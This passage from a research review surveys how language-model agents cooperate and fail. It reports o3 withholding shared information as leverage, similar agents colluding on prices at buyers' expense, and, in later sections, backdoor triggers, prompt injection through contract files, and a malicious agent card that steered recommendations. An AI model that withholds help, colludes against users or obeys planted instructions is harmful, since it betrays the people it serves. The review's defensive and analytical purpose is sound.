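The researchers then added four rules to the prompt. Agents had to cite a source for every claim, ask their partner a specific question early, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and have their partner redo the working before they finished. The rules recovered 38% of the tax, with a margin of error of 14 points. Agents took fewer turns but wrote 43% more text. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the main results show an average score gain of 0.079, while a separate comparison of dialogue lengths implies only 0.037.

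Dropping the rule about redoing the working cut the recovery from 38% to 10%. Dropping the rule about combining facts made almost no difference, although failing to combine facts had been the best single predictor of failure. That lapse may be more a symptom of a bad conversation than a cause, or the other three rules may already lead agents to combine what they know. For A and B, the most useful rule would probably be that neither can send the summary until the other has traced each conclusion back to the clauses.

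### Agents that ignore feedback

In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) counted failures in 400 conversations between copies of GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. The pairs succeeded in 60.5% of the conversations. They did best at finding the differences between two pictures (80%) and at filling in a grid where one agent could place only crosses and the other only noughts (73%). They did worse when one agent guided the other across a map that only the guide could see (55%) or described abstract shapes for the other to put in order (34%).

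GPT-4o also read the transcripts and listed 1,621 failures, which the researchers grouped by similarity.

| Type of failure | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not verifying the state of the task | Both agents declared a grid finished when the checking tool still reported a difference | 34.7% |
| Not using feedback | An agent resubmitted a sequence that the system had already rejected | 21.2% |
| Unclear communication | An agent referred vaguely to items near a towel | 17.4% |
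| Not tracking progress | A guide sent its partner right, into an obstacle, then down and right into another | 15.1% |
| Poor spatial reasoning | A guide planned a route through an obstacle on its own map | 6.0% |
| Misreading an image | An agent misread the crosses and noughts in the target pattern | 5.6% |

Poor verification was the most common failure, but ignored feedback was more closely linked to unsuccessful conversations, appearing in 79% of them and only 22% of successful ones. Poor verification appeared in 89% of successful conversations and 70% of unsuccessful ones, perhaps because successful pairs checked more often and so had more chances to check badly. Pairs that hadn't finished after 12 of their 30 turns had a 37% chance of succeeding, which fell to 19% after 20 turns.

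Instructions aimed at all six types raised the success rate to 70.5%. The gain is statistically significant for the four tasks combined but not for any single task. The study also did not test GPT-4o alone, so some of these failures may have little to do with teamwork. For example, an agent that misreads a picture would probably misread it without a partner too.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

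The agents described so far seem to have tried to help each other but done it badly. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, looked for agents that could help but didn't. In their game, ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds and hold 100 pieces of information among them. Each agent always has two tasks that require four pieces, and a public directory shows who holds what. Asking and sending are free, the sender keeps its copy, and every agent is prompted to maximise the group's revenue.

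The best strategy is to ask every holder for what is missing, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A task then takes two rounds, so the group should finish about 10 × 2 × 20/2 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this strategy finished 204.

To separate inability from unwillingness, Yadav and colleagues automated requests and sharing separately. An agent mainly has to decide whether to share when requests are automated, and only has to ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks when sharing is automated. The table gives output as a percentage of the program's, then the change in output from two remedies.

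| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Sharing automated | Explicit instructions | Payment for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | +2% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | +6% | −5% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | +25% | +20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | +78% | +47% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | +99% | +75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | +21% | +10% |
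| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | +83% | +191% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | +64% | +20% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at asking and submitting, whereas o3 was good at both but poor at sharing. In 39% of the private notes it wrote before acting, o3 planned to withhold information or use it as leverage. In one, it called a piece "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining. Neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Claude Sonnet 4 wrote any such notes. These notes may rationalise a choice rather than cause it, but o3's response to an incentive also suggests that it was withholding information deliberately. When senders earned a tenth of a task's value for each piece they shared, o3's output almost tripled, to about half of the program's.

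The evidence that o3-mini is unwilling to share is weaker. Automating requests should have made the game easier, yet o3-mini's output fell from 50% to 17%. In the ordinary game, it had answered about 95% of requests truthfully. A fixed unwillingness to share can't explain both results, so the automatic requests probably changed its behavior. GPT-5 mini's output also fell, by half.

The explicit instructions gave the best strategy, including sending whatever others ask for, so they address unwillingness as well as inability. This may be why GPT-5 mini gained more from them than from payment, even though its problem seemed to be sharing. A third remedy hid the other agents' earnings, public messages and the agent's own earlier notes. It more than doubled GPT-4.1 mini's very low output but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%.

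Yadav and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's general capability and its output, whereas more capable models clearly did better in mazes. With only eight models, they could have missed a moderate relation. But the games also differ. A pair in a maze shares one result, while each agent in Yadav's game has its own tasks and its own revenue on a public board. Some models apparently treat this as a competition, regardless of the prompt. The manufacturer would be wise not to rank A and B by how many risky clauses each finds.

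### Adding a theory-of-mind module

If agents fail because they don't consider what their partners know, making them do so explicitly might help. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) tests this with three agents that each deliver one resource (food, medicine or security) to the districts of a simulated city. Districts use up 10 units of each resource per turn, and their health falls when stocks run low.

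In one version, agents also had to write down what they expected the others to do. In another, they wrote down their own beliefs about the city, and a logic program checked these for contradictions and sent them back for correction. A third version did both, and a fourth did neither.

The effect depended on the model. GPT-4o did well in every version, so it had little room to improve. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved with both additions. Llama 3.1 8B did best when it only predicted the others, and got worse when it also had to write down its own beliefs. Weaker models often made wrong predictions and then acted on them. All five models are old. Kostka and Chudziak ran no significance tests, so the differences between versions may be partly due to chance.

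A module like this gives an agent no new information. The same model just writes one more paragraph, and even a correct prediction gives the agent only literal theory of mind. Writing out an opponent's strategy had similarly mixed effects in hide-and-seek. The agents in the city also announced their plans in a shared log, which left little to predict. The adaptive agents, which had no such log, gained a lot from estimating a partner's order of reasoning.

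### Fixed formats and shared records

Another remedy is to give agents less to work out about each other. A rule that the row always comes first in coordinates would have prevented the misunderstanding between the two copies of Grok 3. Davidson and colleagues object that nobody can write a protocol in advance for every situation, or impose one on agents that other companies control. Researchers designed several standard languages for agents in the 1990s, but in 1998 Munindar Singh observed that agents from different vendors still couldn't communicate. These objections matter less inside one organisation, such as the manufacturer, which can tell A and B which page numbers to use.

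A format can also omit too much. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, compared messages that contain only a recommended action with messages that give probabilities. In their mathematical example, *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the probability that "yes" is the right answer is

0.5 + 0.20*b*₁ + 0.15*b*₁*b*₂ + 0.10*b*₁*b*₂*b*₃.

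Alice knows *b*₁ and *b*₃, and Bob knows *b*₂. Suppose the values are +1, −1 and +1. Alice can't predict the terms that contain *b*₂, so she reports 0.7. Bob adds his information and reports 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.55. Alice infers that *b*₂ is −1 and works out the true probability, 0.45, so the best answer is "no". If they could send only "yes" or "no", both would say "yes", and Alice would learn nothing from Bob's reply. They would choose the wrong answer in a quarter of all cases.

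Exchanging probabilities helps only if they are accurate. When Shi and colleagues had GPT-5, GPT-4.1 mini and two small GPT-5.4 models exchange probabilities for the next move in a maze, the models mostly did no better than when they exchanged moves. The researchers then trained a small network on 100 mazes to correct each reported probability before passing it on. After four rounds of messages, the corrections at least doubled the share of mazes solved. Much of the gain may be specific to these mazes, where the right move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4 nano, a rule that replaced every recommendation to go up or left did about as well as the network.

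Teams did worst when agents passed on their whole responses, including their reasoning. The two models tested this way solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4 nano could solve more than 85% when working alone with the full map.

The simplest shared record would give one agent everything. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, an agent with both partial views scored 93% to 97% as high as an agent with the whole problem, and far higher than a pair of agents did. If one agent can read all eighty pages, the manufacturer probably shouldn't split the contract. Splitting makes sense when the material is too long for one agent or partly confidential. A record of who knows what isn't enough by itself. The agents in Yadav and colleagues' game had one, and many still failed to ask for information or share it.

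None of these experiments tested a large team on a real project. Four used pairs, one used three agents and the largest used ten copies of one model. Sun and colleagues expect larger groups to behave differently, partly because their members also have to decide who speaks when. The main kind of team in use in mid-2026 is a coding agent that launches helpers. These agents have a common record in their shared code repository, and automated tests can catch some errors that teammates miss. But Davidson and colleagues point out that coding agents that see different files still have to agree on folder structure, coding conventions and package versions.

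## When do self-interested agents that model each other cooperate?

The planning agent and the selling agent have different principals, so their interests would conflict even if they never misunderstood each other. They could still help each other. The planning agent could reveal when the manufacturer really needs its deliveries, and the selling agent could reveal when the supplier's factory has spare capacity. Suppose each disclosure saves the other side 2 units of money and loses the discloser 1 unit through weaker bargaining power. Both sides gain if both disclose, but each does better by keeping quiet, whatever the other does.

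### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Disclosing counts as cooperating, and keeping quiet as defecting. The payoffs below are for the case where each side starts with 1 unit, with the planning agent's payoff listed first.

| | Selling agent cooperates | Selling agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Planning agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

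Suppose the planning agent expects the selling agent to cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating earns 2*p* on average, and defecting earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*. Defecting earns 1 more whatever *p* is, so predicting the selling agent more accurately wouldn't change the planning agent's choice. The same calculation applies to the selling agent, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, although both agents would prefer mutual cooperation.

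*Reasonably reasoning agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* proves that agents which form beliefs about others from past behaviour, and learn to make the best response, eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. Their behaviour is then stable, but the outcome can still be bad for everyone. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on the payoffs above and on three similar games. In single rounds, the recent models almost always defected, and only GPT-4o often cooperated.

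The planning agent can gain from cooperating only if its choice affects the selling agent's choice or is at least evidence about it. Cooperating lowers the planning agent's payoff by 1, and the selling agent's cooperation raises it by 2, so cooperating must raise the probability that the selling agent cooperates by more than one half.

### Anticipating what a partner will learn

Repeated play can create this link. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *δ* of another, and that the selling agent cooperates until the planning agent defects, then defects forever. If the planning agent always cooperates, its average total is 2/(1 − *δ*). If it defects from the start, it earns 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). With *δ* = 0.8, these totals are 10 and 7. Cooperating earns more whenever *δ* is above one half. Tit-for-tat, a more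 forgiving strategy that copies the partner's last move, did very well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980.

To benefit from this, the planning agent has to predict how the selling agent will react, not just what it will do next. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program shifts its strategy towards whatever earned more reward, often misses such reactions because it treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment. Two such learners tend to end up defecting.

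Foerster, Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), known as LOLA. Let *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' strategies, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner changes *θ*₁ to increase *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂). A LOLA learner changes *θ*₁ to increase

*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂), where Δ*θ*₂ = *η* ∂*V*₂/∂*θ*₂.

Δ*θ*₂ is the partner's next learning step, and *η* is the partner's learning rate. Because Δ*θ*₂ depends on the LOLA learner's own strategy, *θ*₁, the learner can choose a strategy that teaches its partner to behave better.

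For example, suppose the selling agent cooperates with probability *c* in every round. The planning agent returns each act of cooperation in the next round with probability *r*, and never cooperates after a defection. The planning agent earns 1 + 2*c* − *rc* per round, and the selling agent earns 1 − *c* + 2*rc*. Let *c* = 0.2, *r* = 0.5 and *η* = 0.1. An ordinary learner in the planning agent's position would lower *r*, because its payoff falls by 0.2 per unit increase in *r*. A LOLA learner also counts the effect of *r* on the selling agent's next step, which adds 0.3 per unit. The total is +0.1, so it raises *r*. Once *r* exceeds one half, the selling agent earns more by cooperating more.

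In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA learners learned tit-for-tat and cooperated, while two ordinary learners did not. However, LOLA assumes that the partner takes one ordinary learning step. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is false when the partner also uses LOLA. Each agent then expects to shape the other without being shaped in return, which researchers have called "arrogant" behaviour. LOLA also needs the partner's parameters or an estimate of them, and the planning agent can't inspect the selling agent's parameters.

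Language-model agents can influence one another's learning without such access. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents that did this just by playing. In some games they steered their partners into behaviour they could exploit, and in others towards an outcome that was good for both.

### From extortion to cooperation

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that cooperation can emerge between agents with no built-in assumptions about how their partners learn. Their agents were small neural networks that played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, with every payoff 1 lower than in the table above. Each agent played half its training games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and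 one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had.

An agent was first trained only against the fixed strategies. It learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and language models do it too.

The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means rewarding a partner just enough to make cooperation worthwhile while keeping most of the gains. In the earlier example, a planning agent with *r* = 0.6 is an extortionist. The selling agent does best by cooperating every time, which earns it 1.2 per round instead of 1, while the planning agent earns 2.4. An agent that adapts well will therefore cooperate. Weis and colleagues' extortionists earned about 0.9 or 1.25 per round, depending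 on the training method, on a scale where mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection earns 0.

Finally, the researchers had two extortionists play each other and continue learning. Each one's attempts to extort pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and training reinforced the change. With a method that predicts and plans ahead, the pairs settled on cooperation. With A2C, a standard method, they moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later ended up in mutual defection. When the researchers trained agents on the full mixture of partners from the start, both methods led to cooperation.

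### Why being told about the partner led to defection

In one variation, Weis and colleagues told each agent at the start of every game whom it faced, giving it the exact probabilities for a fixed strategy or a marker for another learner. These agents ended in mutual defection, as did agents that trained without any fixed strategies.

An agent that knows its partner's strategy doesn't need to learn from the partner's behaviour during the game. The partner therefore can't change the agent's behaviour by rewarding cooperation, and extortion never begins. In this experiment, the agents cooperated because each was uncertain about its partner and so was open to influence.

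Weis and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that the planning agent should avoid finding out who runs the selling agent. The planning agent would still have to learn the selling agent's strategy from its behaviour. The agents in the experiment also had information about their partners throughout training, so the results don't show what would happen if agents were told about their partners after they had learned to cooperate.

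The experiment also used a single game with two actions, and networks far smaller than a language model. Weis and colleagues expect the result to carry over to language models because these already learn in context and train on varied material, but they didn't test this. Training on varied partners is unusual, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that ordinary reinforcement learning can remove a language model's cooperative behaviour.

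### Reading the partner's code

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz showed that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma if each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both then earn 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and that player earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

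Knowing the other program's code helps because each program cooperates only if the other does. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a learner was told only that its partner was another learner, which didn't commit the partner to cooperating. But a test for identical code is fragile, because one extra space in either program would lead both to defect. The providers of the planning agent and the selling agent are also unlikely to publish their code, and reading a language model's weights wouldn't reveal what it will do in a negotiation.

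In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), agents disclose much less. They see only a number that measures how different their strategies are, and they can cooperate if it is low enough.

Some philosophers argue that similarity can justify cooperation even without a conditional strategy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) discusses an agent that plays one round against an exact copy of itself. According to causal decision theory, the agent should consider only what its choice causes. It can't affect the copy's choice, so it should defect. According to evidential decision theory, it should choose the action that would lead it to expect the highest payoff. Cooperating is strong evidence that the copy will cooperate too, which means a payoff of 2 instead of 1.

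In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) extend this reasoning to partners that are only somewhat alike. Suppose two agents would normally defect, and one considers switching to cooperation. If the other would make the same switch with probability *b*, switching earns 2*b* on average, compared with 1 for defecting, so the agent should cooperate if *b* is above one half. Kundu and colleagues accept that an agent following causal decision theory would defect at any value of *b*, and they offer the rule mainly as a description of how language models behave.

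### Language models with a similarity score

To test the rule, Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar their partner's decision-making was to theirs, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of trials, and less at higher levels. These results come from only ten trials per model at each level.

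When the researchers raised the value of the partner's cooperation from 2 to 5 or 9, three models cooperated almost every time once similarity reached 10% to 30%. The rule predicts such a shift, since the break-even point falls to 1/5 or 1/9. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and rarely about the common good. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason causally, treating the partner as a separate decision-maker even at 100% similarity.

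But the source of the score had little effect on the models' choices. In some trials, Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from tests of moral judgment or personality, and in others that it came from random coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma 4 31B treated the coin-toss scores as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. A selling agent could exploit this by inventing a score.

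The models also overestimated their similarity to others. On a set of very hard exam questions, their answers differed so much that a similarity score based on agreement led to almost universal defection, with an average payoff of 1.02. When the models instead read one another's answers and reasoning and judged similarity themselves, the average payoff rose to 1.62. The group did better, but the judgments were poor. A model that cooperates because it considers itself very similar to GPT-5.4 mini will earn nothing.

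*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) used more than 200,000 decisions by seven models to test whether cooperation depends on a partner being a copy of the model or on its making similar choices. When a partner's choices matched their own, models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves. So models that seem to favour their own copies may simply expect the copies to choose as they do.

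Models may also infer that a partner is similar to them without being told. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that planned optimally consistently came to cooperate in simple social dilemmas. Those agents could judge from past play whether a partner behaved like them. Tewolde and colleagues' models may have defected in single rounds because they had no such history.

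### Playing against a named copy

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested what happens when a model hears only that it is playing itself. They used a public goods game, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma with many possible degrees of cooperation. In each of 20 rounds, a player receives 10 points and contributes some of them to a common pool. The researchers multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally, so with two players each one earns

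(10 − *C*) + 1.6*T*/2,

where *C* is the player's own contribution and *T* is the total. Each point contributed returns only 0.8 to the contributor, so a selfish player would give nothing in a single round. But if both give everything, each earns 16 instead of 10.

In the first study, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. The prompt told each model to prioritise collective welfare or its own payoff, or gave neither instruction. In half the games the prompt described the partner as "another AI agent", and in the other half it falsely named the model itself as the partner. The models explained their reasoning before each contribution and saw a reminder of the rules and the partner's name every round. The second study used reworded prompts and dropped the explanations and reminders. There were 100 games for each combination of prompts.

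The table shows how much a model's average contribution changed when it believed it was playing itself, in games where both players had the same kind of prompt.

| Model | Collective, study 1 | Neutral, study 1 | Selfish, study 1 | Collective, study 2 | Neutral, study 2 | Selfish, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
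| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

In the first study, selfish models gave more to a supposed copy. Similarity could explain this, since a player that expects its partner to match its contribution gets back 1.6 points for each point it gives. But the same reasoning should have made the collective models give more too, and they gave less. Long and Teplica suggest that those models may have been wary of defection by a partner as capable as themselves. The effects were much smaller in the second study, and two of the models, when selfish, gave less to a supposed copy. The large effects in the first study may therefore have come partly from repeating the partner's name every round.

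In the third study, four real copies of a model played 50 games together for each prompt. When the prompt gave the partners' name, collective copies of Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round and collective copies of Llama up to 1.5 more, the opposite of the first study's result. Selfish copies of Qwen also contributed up to 2.5 points more, while selfish copies of Llama contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant change. The number of players also changed between the studies, so the reversal may not be due to using real copies.

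A partner's name evidently affects cooperation, but the effect is hard to predict. The size of the payoffs can matter too. *More at Stake* (2026) found that when no payoff exceeded 1, five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. At larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told to be cooperative. Cooperation rates also depended on the language of the prompt.

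### Favouring a group

A shared label can also affect how agents treat each other, even if it doesn't predict how they behave. In *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, Lee (2026) put 20 agents in a simulation and divided them into two arbitrary groups, Kappa and Tilon. On each turn, an agent met a random partner and chose an action such as complimenting, cooperating with or criticising it. Lee tested six small open models in runs of 500 turns.

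All six models treated their own group better when the prompts revealed the partner's group, but the agents showed no favouritism when the prompts hid it. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, complimented members of its own group about 12 percentage points more often. The agents didn't become more hostile overall, so a count of their actions would not have revealed the bias. Limiting how often they could cooperate didn't increase the bias.

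The agents had no payoffs to maximise, so they were showing favouritism rather than cooperating strategically. If larger models share the tendency, a planning agent could favour a supplier's agent just because both carry the logo of the same trade association.

### Changing the rules of the game

The designer of a marketplace can make cooperation worthwhile without changing the agents or telling them they are alike. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways to do this in tests with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), GPT-4o and a small Qwen model.

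With repetition, agents play the same partner every round. With reputation, agents change partners every round but can see a new partner's recent record. Mediation lets an agent hand its decision to a third party with a published plan. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate to it, but defects for an agent that delegates alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent then never earns more by refusing to delegate. With contracts, the agents agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a defector must pay 2 units to a partner that cooperated, cooperating always earns 2 and defecting always earns 1.

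In the table, 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates. The last column shows results from a simulated population in which the models that earn more gradually replace the others.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
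| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support full cooperation in equilibrium. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict which outcome the agents will reach. The low averages came partly from weaker models such as GPT-4o, which scored only 0.24 with mediation. Selection favoured models that used the mediator better.

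Reputation did poorly because the models rarely rewarded good behaviour. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Reputation did even worse when the models saw more history. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier to understand, while each agent has to work out for itself what a record means and how to respond. Agents that could agree on a rule for interpreting records might do better.

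Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got from mutual cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56. Contracts and mediators need someone to enforce the payments or carry out the plan, whereas repetition only requires that the agents expect to meet again and can recognise each other.

Kundu and colleagues' similarity scores also did well by this measure when they were based on tests of moral judgment or personality. The models then achieved about 72% of the possible gain, slightly more than with mediation. They achieved almost none when the scores were based on the hard exam questions.

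### When cooperation harms outsiders

All these scores include only the players' payoffs. If the players are two suppliers that should be competing for the manufacturer's business, their cooperation is price collusion.

Economists often study this with Cournot competition, in which each seller decides how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output, and production costs nothing. In the Nash equilibrium, two sellers produce 4 units each, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If they cut back to 3 units each, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18. The sellers gain 4 in total, while buyers lose 14, because they pay more and buy less.

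In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had language-model agents play a Cournot game and a game about sharing network resources. When the prompts covered several rounds and made clear that one player's gain was not the other's loss, the agents tended to cooperate instead of reaching the Nash equilibrium. Their written reasoning relied heavily on fairness between the players. A Cournot seller that reasons this way may treat its competitor fairly at the buyers' expense, without intending to form a cartel.

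Similarity could make collusion easier. If two suppliers' selling agents run on the same model, each may expect the other to match a high price, even if they never exchange a message. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties. A mediator or an enforceable contract would also help the suppliers collude. Tewolde therefore wants future tests to measure who benefits from cooperation and who is harmed by it. On a scale like CoopEval's, the two sellers in the Cournot example would raise their score from 0 to 1 by cutting their output, even though the buyers would lose more than three times what the sellers gain.

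## What happens when another agent is hostile or compromised?

Two colluding suppliers can raise the prices the manufacturer pays without lying to it. An agent the manufacturer has hired can do more direct damage, because the planning agent acts on what it sends. Suppose a summary of the eighty-page contract leaves out the renewal clause on page 61, this time because someone wanted it left out. Which check would have helped depends on who wanted the omission.

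### An impostor, a dishonest partner and a hijacked one

The sender may be an outsider who writes to the planning agent under B's name. A signature check exposes the impostor unless it has stolen B's key. But the planning agent must already know B's real web address, because an impostor can correctly sign messages from a similar-looking address of its own.

B may also have written the summary itself and left out the clause to please the supplier. In that case the signature is valid, and checking B's identity more carefully doesn't help. It helps to ask who gains from the omission. B's record on this supplier's contracts is also useful if someone caught an earlier omission.

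The summary may also come from A after someone else has taken control of it, even though A itself has no stake in the contract. The supplier could have put hidden instructions in the contract file, or an attacker could have broken into the servers of A's provider. A's signature is still valid, its provider has no motive to cheat, and its good record is genuine, unlike one that accomplices built with false reports. But A earned that record while following its own instructions, and it is now following someone else's. Forty correct summaries are good evidence that A reads contracts well, but they provide almost no evidence about whether this file contains hidden text.

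| Check | Impostor using B's name | B itself serves the supplier | Someone has taken over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Exposes the impostor, unless it has B's key | No help | Usually no help |
| Past record | Misleads, because B earned it | Helps if earlier cheating came to light | Misleads, because A earned it before the takeover |
| Asking what the provider gains | Little help | Helps | Little help |
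| Comparing the summary with the contract | Helps | Helps | Helps |

An agent's good record can make its takeover more harmful, since an attacker gains most from controlling the agent that others check least. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a related danger, in which a highly rated agent reads instructions planted in a low-rated agent's output and passes them on to agents that trust it because of its rating.

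A may also have been compromised before its record began. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in controlled experiments, language models have learned to misbehave only when a certain trigger appears, while their ordinary benchmark results stay normal. The review found no confirmed case of such a backdoor in the weights of a released model. If A had one, forty summaries of contracts that lacked the trigger would not reveal it. The ℵ-IPOMDP's tests for untypical behaviour wouldn't help much either, because they need a series of actions and a single action is enough to do the damage here.

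### Messages and instructions share one channel

An attacker can take over A without breaking into any computer. A language model reads its operator's instructions, the user's request, the contract and its partners' messages as one sequence of tokens. The harness can label who wrote each part, but the labels are also tokens. If a passage in the contract is worded like an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

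Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares prompt injection with an older problem, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text to the database separately, but language models have no such separation. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) quotes the centre's technical director as saying that in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", so it may never be possible to rule out prompt injection completely.

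Developers can try to detect attacks, mark which text is data, or train models to prioritize their operator's instructions. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. It recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that outsiders can manipulate into using its powers on their behalf.

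The planning agent should grant some requests from a partner, such as a request from A for a clearer scan of page 12, so it can't solve the problem by ignoring them all. It has to judge which requests its principal would want it to grant, and it makes that judgment with the same model that the attacker is trying to influence.

### Agent cards that deceive with a valid signature

The planning agent is exposed even while it is deciding which agent to hire, because it reads agent cards to choose. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) studies this stage. A correctly signed card can still deceive the agent that reads it. B's provider can sign a card that exaggerates B's accuracy, or one that contains a sentence meant to steer the model reading it. An attacker who breaks into a respected company's website can replace its card and benefit from any approval the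 company has already earned.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues requested a card from 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid ones. Two people independently labelled each card, agreed on 300 and settled the rest by discussion. They judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained an instruction for agents recommending cryptocurrency tools to put its own service first. The aim was to win business, not to steal. The labels rest only on each card's text, so a card with plausible but false claims would count as benign.

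The SECCARD defence examines a card before the planning agent uses it. It checks that the required fields are present, then applies fixed rules to detect warning signs such as disguised characters, suspicious addresses and exaggerated claims. A separate language model also assesses the text's intended effect. This model has no tools or memory, so a card that hijacks it can corrupt its verdict but can't make it take any other action.

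The main tests compared nine models as judges. Besides the real cards, the researchers used 60 benign cards and 600 altered versions, made by adding each of ten kinds of manipulation to each benign card. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | Real cards: bad ones caught (of 28) | Real cards: benign ones flagged (of 282) | Altered cards caught (of 600) | Unaltered cards flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
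| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% |

False alarms are the main drawback. Of GPT-5.5's 39 alarms on real cards, 14 were false. If only one card in a hundred were bad, the same error rates would make about 85% of its alarms false. Each false alarm would deprive an honest provider of a job or take up someone's time.

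The tests measured whether the judge flagged a card, not whether a planning agent that read it would have hired the wrong agent. They also don't cover attackers who keep revising a card until it passes. SECCARD can't catch a provider that publishes an honest card and then cheats in its work.

### Agents that misjudged who was asking

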